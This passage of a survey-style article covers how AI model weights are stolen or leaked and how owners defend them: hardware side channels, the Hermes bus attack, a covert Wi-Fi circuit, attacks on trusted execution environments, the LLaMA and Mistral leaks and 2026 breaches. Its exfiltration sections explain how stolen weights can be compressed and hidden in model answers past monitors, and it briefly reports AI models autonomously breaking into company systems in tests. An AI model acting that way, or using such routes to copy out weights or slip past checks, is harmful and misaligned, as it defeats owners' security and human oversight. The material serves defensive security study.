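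Meltdown was more direct because it let a program read another program's memory. Jeong, Ryu and Hur used it to extract the structure of a running network, and in principle the same method could also read the weights. But operating systems have blocked Meltdown since 2018 and newer processors don't have the flaw, so a pirate would now need a similar, unpatched vulnerability.

*DeepSteal* recovers part of the weights using Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips in which repeatedly reading one row of cells can flip bits in adjacent rows. Whether a bit flips depends partly on the bits stored beside it, so an attacker whose data lie next to the victim's can infer some of the victim's bits by watching which of their own flip.

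This is slow and leaves gaps, so the attacker targets the most significant bits. Suppose the weights are 8-bit whole numbers from −128 to 127. A first bit of 0 means the weight is at least 0, and a second bit of 1 then places it between 64 and 127. To fill in the missing bits, the attacker trains a new network of the same shape, with a penalty that pulls each weight towards the middle of its known range. On CIFAR-10, copies of residual networks such as ResNet18 reached more than 90% accuracy.

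The result is between a surrogate and a copy. Its weights come from the pirate's training, but many lie near the owner's values and in the owner's order. A watermark that depends on the rough size of the weights might survive, but one that depends on their last few bits would not. Nayan and colleagues report reproducing the attack with the published code.

In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits announced LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination that let one program read data another had left in the GPU's small, fast working memory. The researchers used it to reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another user, but they did not recover the chatbot's weights.

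### The link between processor and GPU

Some owners sell customers a machine with the model already installed and charge a yearly licence fee. The owner can encrypt the disk and protect the main processor, but the weights still have to reach the GPU. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) studied machines that sent them unencrypted over PCIe, the link between the processor and the GPU. Because the machine is in their own building, a dishonest customer can attach a bus analyser, an instrument engineers use to record traffic on such links.

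The recording is hard to interpret. Classifying one picture produces millions of packets, of which only 1% to 2% are useful, and many arrive out of order. The packets also don't include each layer's type, because the main processor has already dealt with that. But the GPU runs a different small program for each type of layer, and these programs cross the link too. Zhu and colleagues ran networks they knew and built a database matching each program to a type of layer. They could then look up the programs in the victim's traffic, work out the architecture and put the weights in their places.

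On three different Nvidia cards, the attack recovered all the parameters of each of three networks (a digit classifier, a VGG and a ResNet) in 5 to 17 minutes, from the traffic for a single image. The copies had the same accuracy as the originals on 10,000 test images. They are exact copies, with the same parameters in the same order, so they would carry any watermark that the original had. Neither query attacks nor power measurements have achieved this for networks of this size.

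Nayan and colleagues note that the attack is limited by the analyser's memory, which must be large enough to hold the recording. Loading a language model with 70 billion 16-bit weights would send 140 gigabytes across the link. They could not reproduce the result because Zhu and colleagues released no code. There is little reason to doubt it, though, since the attack reads numbers that the machine actually sends and has little to guess.

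### A chip that broadcasts its weights

A dishonest manufacturer could build a device that leaks model weights. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) added a small hidden circuit that reads the weights from memory and passes them to the device's Wi-Fi transmitter. The victim later loads a model onto the device and uses it normally. The pirate needs only a special receiver within Wi-Fi range and knowledge of the model's architecture.

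Each Wi-Fi transmission begins with a fixed signal, spread over several frequencies, that helps the receiver synchronise. The hidden circuit makes a frequency 15% weaker to send a 1 and leaves it unchanged to send a 0. Using eight frequencies, it sends one byte per transmission, or about 3,105 bytes per second. An ordinary receiver synchronises as usual and does not detect the change.

At this rate, a small digit classifier of 246,824 bytes takes 79 seconds to copy. The largest network tested, the 22-million-byte image classifier MobileNetV3-Large, takes just under two hours. With a strong signal, fewer than one bit in 100 million was wrong, which would mean at most about two wrong bits in MobileNetV3-Large. All the stolen networks were as accurate as the originals.

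With a weaker signal, about 7 bits in 10,000 were wrong. That ruined most of the copies, because a single wrong bit can make a 32-bit weight enormous. The pirate can correct this by receiving the weights several times and taking a majority vote on each bit. With three copies, the vote gives the wrong bit only if at least two copies have it wrong. If *p* is the chance of an error in one copy, the probability of this is about 3*p*², or 1.5 in a million here. Nine copies were enough for every network tested, although receiving the largest network nine times would take nearly 18 hours.

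Barbaza and colleagues built and measured the radio link, but their prototype had no AI chip, and they supplied the weights from outside. They therefore assumed that the weights could get from the weight memory to the transmitter, which is plausible if the attacker designs or makes the whole chip. Few pirates do, but an owner who buys hardware from an untrusted supplier has more reason to worry, particularly since the added circuit was too small to be noticeable by its size or power use.

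### Trusted execution environments

The main defence against reading weights from memory is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates its code and data from everything else on the machine, including the operating system, and from whoever controls the machine. A TEE can also prove remotely, with a signed message, that it is genuine and which program it is running, which is called attestation. The model's owner can send the model encrypted and release the key only after checking this message.

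A TEE would stop most of the attacks on phone apps, because the decrypted model would never appear in memory that the phone's owner can read. But speed is an obstacle, because a TEE on a phone can't easily use the GPU, and Sun and colleagues found that 54% of the apps with models used it. Nayan and colleagues add that TEEs often have too little memory for a large model. Of the designs they survey, OMG protects a whole TensorFlow Lite model but can't use the GPU, while Graviton extends the protection to the GPU but requires changes to the chip.

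For servers, Nvidia sells GPUs with a confidential computing mode that works with a TEE on the main processor. The GPU and the TEE encrypt the data they send each other, so the analyser in the Hermes attack would record only scrambled data. Huang and colleagues expect that such hardware may eventually solve the problem for phones too. It would not protect against a chip maker who builds in a leak, because the TEE's security depends on the chip maker being trustworthy.

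### Designs that shield only some layers

Because TEEs are slow, some designs protect only part of the network. DarkneTZ runs chosen layers inside the TEE and leaves the rest outside. A pirate can then copy the unprotected layers exactly and has to replace only those inside the TEE.

A pirate who has copied only some of the layers can keep those fixed and train new ones to replace the rest. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* calls this "freeze-and-retrain" and lists it among the known kinds of model theft. Qaiss and colleagues did much the same in their simulated power attack. If the owner started from a public model, the pirate can use that model's corresponding layers as a starting point for the new ones.

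The pirate may also be able to calculate the hidden weights from the data that passes between the TEE and the rest of the device. Nayan and colleagues warn that this traffic leaks information about the model. If a hidden layer with 512 inputs only multiplies by weights and adds biases, someone who sees its inputs and outputs gets one linear equation per neuron from each run. Each neuron has 513 unknowns (512 weights and one bias), so 513 independent runs are enough to solve for the whole layer, as with logistic regression.

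If the hidden part also contains ReLU neurons, copying it is the same problem that query attacks on small networks try to solve. Those attacks need exact outputs and full control over the inputs, which is partly why they looked unrealistic. A pirate who controls everything outside the TEE may have both. Zheng and colleagues copied a transformer block with over a million parameters under similar conditions. A single shielded block could therefore be easier to copy than the same block deep inside a model that customers reach only through an API.

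ShadowNet tries to avoid this by disguising the weights before the GPU does the heavy multiplications. It changes them with a secret transformation and random noise, and the TEE then removes the effect of both from the results. A useful disguise has to do more than multiply all of a neuron's weights by a secret number and divide the result by it inside the TEE. That would hide only the neuron's scale, because the ratios between its weights would stay the same.

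### Attacks on encrypted memory

TEEs on servers encrypt the data they keep in main memory so that someone who taps the memory chips can't read it. In 2025 researchers showed that this protection is weaker than many customers probably assumed. Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a circuit board that costs about $50 and sits between the processor and the memory. The board secretly redirects memory addresses to get round the encryption in both Intel's and AMD's TEEs.

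TEE.fail, from a group that included researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, records the encrypted traffic to newer memory chips with equipment costing under $1,000. The memory encryption always scrambles the same value at the same address in the same way, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys, including those that Intel's TEEs use for attestation. With such a key, a pirate can pass off an ordinary computer as a protected one. An owner who checks the signed attestation message before releasing a model would then send the weights to the pirate. The researchers showed that this also undermines attestation for Nvidia's confidential computing.

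Neither group set out to steal a neural network, and both attacks require someone to open the server. Intel and AMD responded that physical attacks of this kind are outside their products' threat model, meaning they never promised to stop them. That may be reasonable for a server in a guarded data centre, but it is much less reassuring when the machine belongs to the customer, as in the Hermes attack, or when the model's owner doesn't trust the company that runs the data centre.

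### What each attack obtained

| Attack | Access needed | What the attacker recovered | Grade of copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected app models (Sun and colleagues, Guyomard and colleagues) | The downloaded app or its files | All parameters, as shipped | Exact |
| Encrypted app models (Sun and colleagues, Huang and colleagues) | A phone on which the pirate can run the app and inspect its memory | All parameters, from 18 of 29 apps and 19 of 21 models | Exact |
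| Reuse through the app's own code (Ren and colleagues) | A phone that the pirate controls | Use of the model in 1,250 of 1,511 apps | No parameter copy |
| *Cache Telepathy* | A program on the victim's processor | Layer sizes | Architecture only |
| Meltdown | A program on a computer without the 2018 fixes | Structure of the network | Architecture only |
| *DeepSteal* | A program whose data lie next to the victim's in memory | Some bits of the weights | Surrogate close to the owner's weights, over 90% accurate on CIFAR-10 |
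| LeftoverLocals | A program on the victim's GPU | A chatbot's answers | None |
| Hermes (Zhu and colleagues) | Physical access to the link between processor and GPU | All parameters of three image classifiers | Exact, with the same accuracy |
| Wi-Fi leak (Barbaza and colleagues) | A hidden circuit in the chip, a receiver nearby and the architecture | All parameters, apart from rare wrong bits | Exact or nearly so, with the same accuracy |

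## How have the weights of hosted models been stolen or leaked?

A pirate can rarely attach an instrument to a server in a guarded data centre. But the owner's engineers need the weights to train, test and run the model, and some owners also give copies to customers, outside researchers or cloud companies. A thief could use these people's logins to copy the weights, or one of those people could leak them.

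*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is probably the fullest public study of these routes. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of leading AI companies and six government security specialists. It listed 38 methods an attacker might use to reach the weights and asked the experts which kinds of attacker could use each.

### Which attackers did RAND expect to succeed?

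RAND divides attackers into five grades and sets out a security level to match each of them.

| Attacker | People and time | Budget, up to | Examples of what the matching security level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Two-step logins, records of who opened sensitive files |
| Professional | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy monitored |
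| Crime group or insider | Ten experienced people, several months | $1 million | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
| State agency | 100 people, a year | $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| State agency's top priority | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | Storage on a network with no outside connection |

Insiders usually have much less money than a crime group, but they start with access that outsiders have to gain. RAND groups the two because defending against either costs about the same. The second security level doesn't cover hostile employees, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company that stops at that level. In 2024, RAND considered the fifth level out of reach.

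RAND scores each method for each grade of attacker from 1 (at most a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%), assuming that the target is an average technology company with basic security. Success only means that the method brings the attacker closer to the weights, so a high score doesn't mean that the attacker would probably steal the model. If a theft takes three independent steps and each has a 60% chance of success, all three will succeed only 22% of the time. But if ten such attackers try separately, there is a 91% chance that at least one succeeds.

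The next table gives RAND's nine categories in plain words, with a real case of each. None of these cases involved stolen weights. The last column shows the weakest attacker with at least a 60% chance of succeeding using the category's easiest method.

| Category | Real case | Weakest attacker with at least a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Hackers got into the password company LastPass through an employee's home computer, using a flaw for which a fix had existed for two years | Professional |
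| Stealing logins | A hacker deceived an Uber employee and got past the company's two-step login | Professional |
| Breaking the system that checks logins | Hackers forged passes to Microsoft's cloud | State agency's top priority |
| Going round the main defences | A thief took a US government laptop holding copies of 17.5 million people's records | State agency |
| Attacking AI software or the model itself | Someone slipped a malicious component into a test version of PyTorch, a popular AI toolkit | Crime group or insider |
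| Reaching isolated data or networks | Malicious software crossed into disconnected networks on USB sticks | State agency |
| Getting physical access | Attackers posing as cleaners put devices that record typing on a London bank's computers | Crime group or insider |
| Attacking a supplier | Hackers reached the retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning contractor | Crime group or insider |
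| Recruiting or pressuring people | Police arrested two US sailors accused of selling military information to China | Crime group or insider |

RAND gives query attacks and physical measurements at most a 20% chance of success for a crime group, and 40% to 60% even when the theft is a state agency's top priority. The experts' opinions of query attacks varied more widely than these scores, from very easy to obviously infeasible. Many experts thought a large model has too many weights for anyone to read them all from a chip's emissions. RAND is more concerned that an attacker could read a short encryption key that way and then decrypt the whole file.

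Some methods, such as placing an agent among the company's recruits or sending in soldiers, are realistic only for states. RAND counts eight of these in its text but lists nine in its table of scores. The experts agreed much less about state agencies than about weaker attackers. Some thought the third security level would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

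They did agree that confidential computing was an important next step, but the attacks on encrypted memory described in the previous section have since exposed a weakness in it.

These estimates are more than two years old. RAND marked seven of the 38 methods as likely to change very quickly: social engineering (tricking people into helping), password cracking, and all five methods in the AI category. RAND gave distillation, one of those five, a 20% to 40% chance for both crime groups and ordinary state operations. If the American agencies' accusations of September 2026 are right, several companies had been distilling leading models since 2024, and that estimate was too low.

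*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up report on the know-how behind AI models, is meant to supplement the 2024 framework for weights, not replace it. Its experts thought that attackers of every grade could easily get secrets through people, whereas the 2024 scores gave amateurs and lone professionals at most a 20% chance of bribing or blackmailing an employee. The newer judgment doesn't really revise those scores, because an engineer can give away a technique in conversation but can't pass on a billion weights that way.

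### Two leaks of whole models

By 2024, RAND counted one leading model, or arguably two, whose weights had leaked irretrievably. It cites news reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. No one has shown that either leak required a break-in.

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights, which Meta granted case by case for non-commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. James Vincent reported in *Meta's Powerful AI Language Model Has Leaked Online* (The Verge, 2023) that a researcher had compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched exactly.

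Meta did not publicly name the person responsible. The files would have done little to identify the leaker, since everyone Meta approved apparently downloaded the same ones. Meta could have marked each recipient's copy differently, although the leaker might then have tried to remove the mark.

The Mistral leak came from a customer. In late January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a 70-billion-parameter language model to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only through its API. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was his company's. Carl Franzen's *Mistral CEO Confirms "Leak" of New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* (2024) quotes his explanation that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. Mensch called it an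 old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2. He suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral, and didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the files.

The leaked weights had only about two to five bits each, so someone had rounded them heavily. Mensch's statement leaves it unclear whether Mistral did this before giving the customer the model or the leaker did it afterwards. If Mistral did it, the public got an exact copy of the customer's file. If the leaker did it, the public got an approximate copy, with the neurons still in their original order.

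Mensch also said that the leaked version was "watermarked", which seems to be the only basis for later reports of a watermark. He didn't say what kind it was or whether it had led Mistral to the employee. Mistral could also have found the source by asking the few customers who had the model. The case is therefore weak evidence that watermarks can identify a leaker, but it shows that at least one company says it marks the weights it gives to customers.

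These leaks involved far larger models than any that researchers have copied through queries. The largest near-perfect copies of whole networks made that way have about 100,000 parameters, and the largest LLaMA model is 650,000 times bigger. The person who posted it did not have to calculate or measure anything, which helps explain why the documented leaks of whole large models have come from people with access.

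To guard against insiders, RAND mainly recommends giving fewer people access to the weights and having them work through software that prevents copying the file. Some of its experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. But neither the access limits nor the software would have stopped these two leaks if the leakers were an approved researcher and a customer's employee, because such people already had the files.

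No public evidence suggests that a rival or a government was behind either leak. But RAND warns that spies can exploit the motives of people like the leakers. A recruiter could hide who they work for and pose as a campaigner for openness when approaching an employee who thinks the company is too secretive.

### Breaches and insider cases since then

In the clearest recent case of intruders reaching private weights, someone used internal credentials at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. Fireworks discovered this on 6 October 2026. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the company first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models. On 9 November it announced that the attacker had reached "incomplete model weights" in a limited number of accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*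 (2026) gives the wording as "secrets, datasets and incomplete models".

A second break-in, on 24 October, came through an outside cloud company that hosted some of Fireworks' research machines. Claims Journal, citing an unnamed source, reports that it involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

"Incomplete" could mean that the models were still in training or that the attacker reached only parts of them. If the models were still in training, their owners may not have watermarked them yet, since many schemes add the mark at the end of training. The reports don't say whether the attacker downloaded any weights. The models belonged to customers, and nothing suggests that a leading company's best model was among them.

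The attackers were probably not looking for weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks blamed a criminal group for the first break-in and linked both break-ins to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal companies' access to language models and resell it. Google's investigators have seen LLMjacking run up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day. The criminals can use a model without having its weights, and the victim pays for the computers. For a thief who only wants money, this looks like a better business than stealing a huge file and finding the hardware to run it.

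Fireworks customers Uber, Cursor and Notion each traced a breach of their own to the company. They reported the exposure of driving licence data, coding session records and chat transcripts, but not of weights. David explains that Cursor had given Fireworks a key to some of its stored data, which contained further credentials. The attacker used those credentials to plant a tampered program on Cursor's software marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. An attack on a cloud company could spread in the same way to an owner who stores weights there.

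Anthropic also had an intrusion through third-party software in 2026. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that AI agents run by the security start-up Cathedral took less than 12 hours to get into the company's business systems, where they reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said no model weights or source code were exposed and Cathedral had overstated the risk. Business systems and weights should be on separate networks, so access to one doesn't imply access to the other. But internal messages could help an attacker learn who has access to the weights and impersonate a colleague.

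Insiders have also taken or sought secrets other than weights. On 9 October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers. The charges did not concern the weights of a Google model.

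### Would the public hear about a theft?

No company seems to have confirmed that an outsider stole the complete weights of what was then a leading model. How reassuring this is depends on what a thief would do with the weights.

The absence of any report of a theft is good evidence against a public leak but very weak evidence against espionage. Suppose, using invented percentages, that we start with a 50% chance that a theft has happened. If the thief would publish the weights, as happened with LLaMA, there might be a 90% chance that we would have heard about it, so hearing nothing should reduce our estimate to about 9%. If the thief were a spy agency, the chance of hearing might be only 10%, and hearing nothing would reduce our estimate to just 47%.

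The experts RAND interviewed give some reason to take the lower figure seriously. Many of those who had worked in national security said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also says that most skilled intruders stay in a network for years before anyone finds them. Even when a company knows about an attack, its first account may be wrong. Fireworks, for example, took about a month to discover that the attacker had reached weights.

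Both documented leaks came from people with access, but this doesn't prove that most thefts happen that way. Leaks posted online are public, while spies try to keep their thefts secret. Secrecy also limits what watermarks can do. An owner can check for a mark in a model that a pirate sells or publishes, but not in one that a foreign agency uses only on its own computers.

### How does AI change the cost of a break-in?

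A sophisticated attack used to require, above all, the time of skilled people, which is why RAND's grades include people and months as well as money. AI can now do much of this work. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. OpenAI has described the incident, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists datasets and credentials, but not weights, among what the models reached.

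The best evidence on cost comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The test used a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research along the way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

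At $168 a run, RAND's amateur could afford five attempts, and its lone professional could afford 59. Even if only one attempt in 20 worked against a real company, 59 attempts on different companies would give a 95% chance of at least one success. RAND had given amateurs at most a 20% chance of finding and using a flaw that nobody else knew about. That score now looks like one of the most out of date, although it was not among those RAND expected to change quickly.

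But the test was easier than a real theft because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. An ordinary customer would have to get past the safeguards first. A pirate who already had the weights of such a model could train the safeguards away, so one successful theft could make the next one easier. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses, but they have to find nearly all of them, while an attacker may need only one.

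AI makes much less difference to an insider who already has the weights. It also doesn't reduce their size, which is a terabyte or more for the largest models, so an attacker who has taken over the network still needs time to move them out unnoticed.

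## How long does it take to move stolen weights out of a data centre?

A model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 3.6 terabytes. Most things that hackers steal are much smaller. For example, they can copy out a file of passwords in seconds without anyone noticing the extra traffic.

A connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry all 3.6 terabytes in 48 minutes, so the model's size protects it only if the owner watches or limits outgoing traffic. The intruder then has to stay within the traffic that the data centre would send anyway, which for a chatbot is mostly answers to customers.

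### Estimating the time

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how long this would take. Their intruder already controls a server that runs the model and can read the unencrypted weights, but can't walk in and copy them to a USB drive. The owner inspects outgoing traffic, so the stolen data can leave only within answers to accounts that the intruder controls. The time in days is

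*T* = *M* · *c* / (*E* · *N* · *s*)

*M* is the size of the model in bits, and *c* is the fraction of that size left after compression. *E* is the number of bits an account receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts, and *s* is the share of the traffic that can carry stolen data. If the owner has a chance *p* of detecting the theft on any given day, a theft that takes *T* days finishes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

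In the text-only case, each account receives ten pages a day, or 240,000 bits. Brown and colleagues assume 200,000 accounts, a usable share of 0.1 and a model of 2.88 × 10¹³ bits. The thief can therefore send 4.8 billion bits, or 600 megabytes, a day. Without compression, the transfer takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. With a 0.1% daily chance of detection, it succeeds about 0.25% of the time. If the thief first compresses the weights to 1/32 of their size, the transfer takes about 188 days and succeeds about 83% of the time.

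Pictures, voice and video shorten the transfer because they contain far more data than text. The table applies the formula to the four kinds of service that Brown and colleagues describe.

| Each account receives daily | Uncompressed | Chance of success | Compressed to 1/32 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.25% | 188 days | 83% |
| The text and one picture | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
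| Also 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.4 hours | over 99.9% |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | over 99.9% | 7 minutes | over 99.9% |

A 1.5-megabyte picture contains 50 times as much data as ten pages of text, so adding one picture a day helps the thief more than 32-fold compression does. The lower rows are more speculative because Brown and colleagues based the usable share of 0.1 on text and, for simplicity, applied it to everything else.

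The weakest assumption is probably that the daily chance of detection stays the same however much data the thief sends. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. If the chance were 1% a day instead of 0.1%, the compressed text-only theft would succeed 15% of the time. The 200,000 accounts are also an upper limit, based on 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 used 24,000 accounts. With that many accounts and a 0.1% daily chance of detection, the same theft would take more than four years and succeed about 21% of the time.

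### How far can a thief compress the weights?

Companies already compress models about two- to fourfold to make them cheaper to run. A thief can compress them further because the compressed file doesn't have to work as it is. The thief can rebuild the full-size network elsewhere and repair the damage from compression with some more training, which costs far less than training a new network.

Brown and colleagues compressed two open models in this way, retrained them and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing gets about 25% of answers right.

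| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | none | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | none | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | about 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

(The paper's own table has its "low" and "high" compression labels the wrong way round.)

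The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per parameter. The larger one lost 22 points, roughly half its advantage over guessing, at about 1.5 bits. But Brown and colleagues retrained the larger model on 50 million tokens and the smaller one on a billion, so the difference may come from the retraining rather than model size.

They suspect that larger models are easier to compress, and suggest that a thief might shrink Llama-3-70B 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter. This figure is based only on the average error in the weights. They didn't have the resources to test the compressed model on any task, and a small average error doesn't guarantee that the model will still answer well.

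The worked example also assumes more compression than the MMLU tests covered, since 1/32 of 16 bits is 0.5 bits per parameter. At 1.15 bits, the text-only theft would take 431 days and succeed 65% of the time. At 3 bits, where the larger model lost five points, it would take about 1,130 days and succeed 32% of the time. The headline figures therefore look optimistic for the thief, but even modest compression makes a nearly hopeless theft plausible.

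Besides a forensic watermark for tracing stolen copies, Brown and colleagues tried two ways of making the weights harder to steal. They trained a model to have less similar weights, which are harder to compress, but this added only 3% to 10% to the time needed to steal it, or at most 19 days on top of the 188. They also considered a proposal to use network symmetries to keep changing the stored weights, so that pieces taken at different times wouldn't fit together. A thief can largely undo this by converting each piece to a standard form. In their test on one layer, repairing the result took only tens of training steps, though repairing all the layers at once was much harder.

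### Limiting what leaves the building

A more direct defence is to cap how much data can leave the servers, as Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed in 2024. If the only cable out carries at most 100 gigabytes a day, an intruder can't send more than that even if they control every machine behind it. The owner can check the total with several simple, independent devices, which is easier than making a whole data centre impossible to hack.

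The post gave a 25% chance that such limits could cheaply stop any theft short of a physical break-in, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. Its author acknowledged not being a security expert.

A cap on outgoing data can't be lower than the traffic customers need. Redwood Research thought that a company's best model might produce about as much data over its lifetime as its weights take up, or at most a few orders of magnitude more. The upper end of that range now looks more realistic. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) estimates that OpenAI sends out about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size. In the worst case, an intruder who used the whole allowance would therefore need only about a day, but the theft would be easy to notice because no customer would get a proper answer during that time.

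Owners can lower the cap by compressing the answers. They put the same small model, one they don't mind losing, at both ends of the cable. It predicts each next word, and the more predictable the text is, the fewer bits the servers have to send. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports compressing ordinary chatbot conversations to 9% of their size without losing anything. When the large model first rewrote its answers to maths and coding problems more briefly, the figure was about 3%. By the post's estimate, this kind of compression would extend the one day to between 5 and 20 days.

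In another version tested, the large model sends only ten yes-or-no answers to questions from the small one. This could extend the time needed to move the weights out to 250 days if it worked reliably, but it doesn't yet. On problems that the small model had failed and the large one could solve, the method led to the right answer between 7% and 72% of the time, depending on the test. On some of the tests, the small model did nearly as well by answering its own questions.

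The thief can also compress the weights. If the owner stores them at 16 bits, a 14-fold reduction would bring the 20 days back down to about a day and a half. A low cap is harder still to maintain when the servers also send out pictures and video, so Brown and colleagues suggest running the language model on separate servers, where the cap only has to allow for text.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing traffic. It expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, which suggests that they weren't that low yet. An accompanying Anthropic report lists the limits among the company's measures against non-state attackers.

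### Re-running the model to check its answers

An upload limit doesn't show whether the answers leaving the data centre are genuine. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking some of them on a separate, trusted server. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the owner records the prompt, the seed and the answer, the trusted server can repeat the calculation and check whether it gets the same tokens.

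Repeating the calculation doesn't expose every altered token, because a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order the second time, and rounding then gives a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. In the experiments, rounding left more than one possible choice for only about 2% of tokens. The checker therefore has to accept a few alternatives, and an intruder can avoid detection only by choosing among them.

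If the checker would accept *k* different tokens at a position in an answer, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ *k* bits, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. If 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the limit averages 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 16 bits if the intruder could choose any token in the vocabulary.

Rinberg and colleagues measured the limit on four open models with up to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an intruder who avoided detection could send less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum. This slows the theft at least 200-fold. In their example of a one-terabyte model and a terabyte of traffic a day, it would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

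The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because an intruder who used the full 16 bits would produce gibberish that a much simpler filter could catch. Brown and colleagues' thief could use only a tenth of the traffic, or about 5 bits per word. The 0.5% limit is roughly 0.1 bits per word, so it would slow that thief by closer to 40-fold, which would still turn the 188 days into about 20 years.

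The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract but as 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the list of contributions. The lower figure is probably the correct one, since the charts show the rate in per cent. The rate is the share of genuine tokens, not of answers, that the checker wrongly classes as dangerous. If such errors were independent, a 500-token answer would contain at least one about 5% of the time at the lower rate and more than 99% of the time at the higher one. Rinberg and colleagues treat a flagged token as a reason to look closer, and leave the owner to decide how many should trigger an investigation.

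The check takes fairly little compute. The trusted server can process a finished answer all at once instead of token by token, which is typically 3 to 10 times as efficient. It also needs to check only a sample of answers. If 1% are altered, checking 460 gives a 99% chance of including at least one altered answer. The same comparison can reveal ordinary software faults, and *DiFR* (2026), a companion paper, uses it to check that a company is running a model correctly, so owners have a reason to adopt it even if they don't expect a theft.

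The limit on the thief depends on several things staying out of the intruder's control:

- The trusted server must run the right code and must not become a way out for the weights itself.
- The logs must record every answer exactly as it left, and nobody must be able to change them later.
- The intruder must not be able to predict which answers the owner will check.
- The intruder must not be able to choose or influence the random numbers.
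- The intruder must have no other way to send data, such as the timing of messages, and no free physical access to the machines.

This is a lot to assume about an intruder who already controls the servers that run the model. Rinberg and colleagues suggest isolating the checking server almost completely, which is feasible because it doesn't have to answer customers quickly. Their experiments left out speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for the large one to approve. Some versions of it would give the intruder more room to hide weight data in the model's output.

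### Keeping false alarms rare

Even a very accurate test will raise a false alarm if the owner runs it long enough. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, designed a test that limits the chance of ever raising one.

The test keeps a running score, which starts at 1. After each answer, the owner multiplies the score by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

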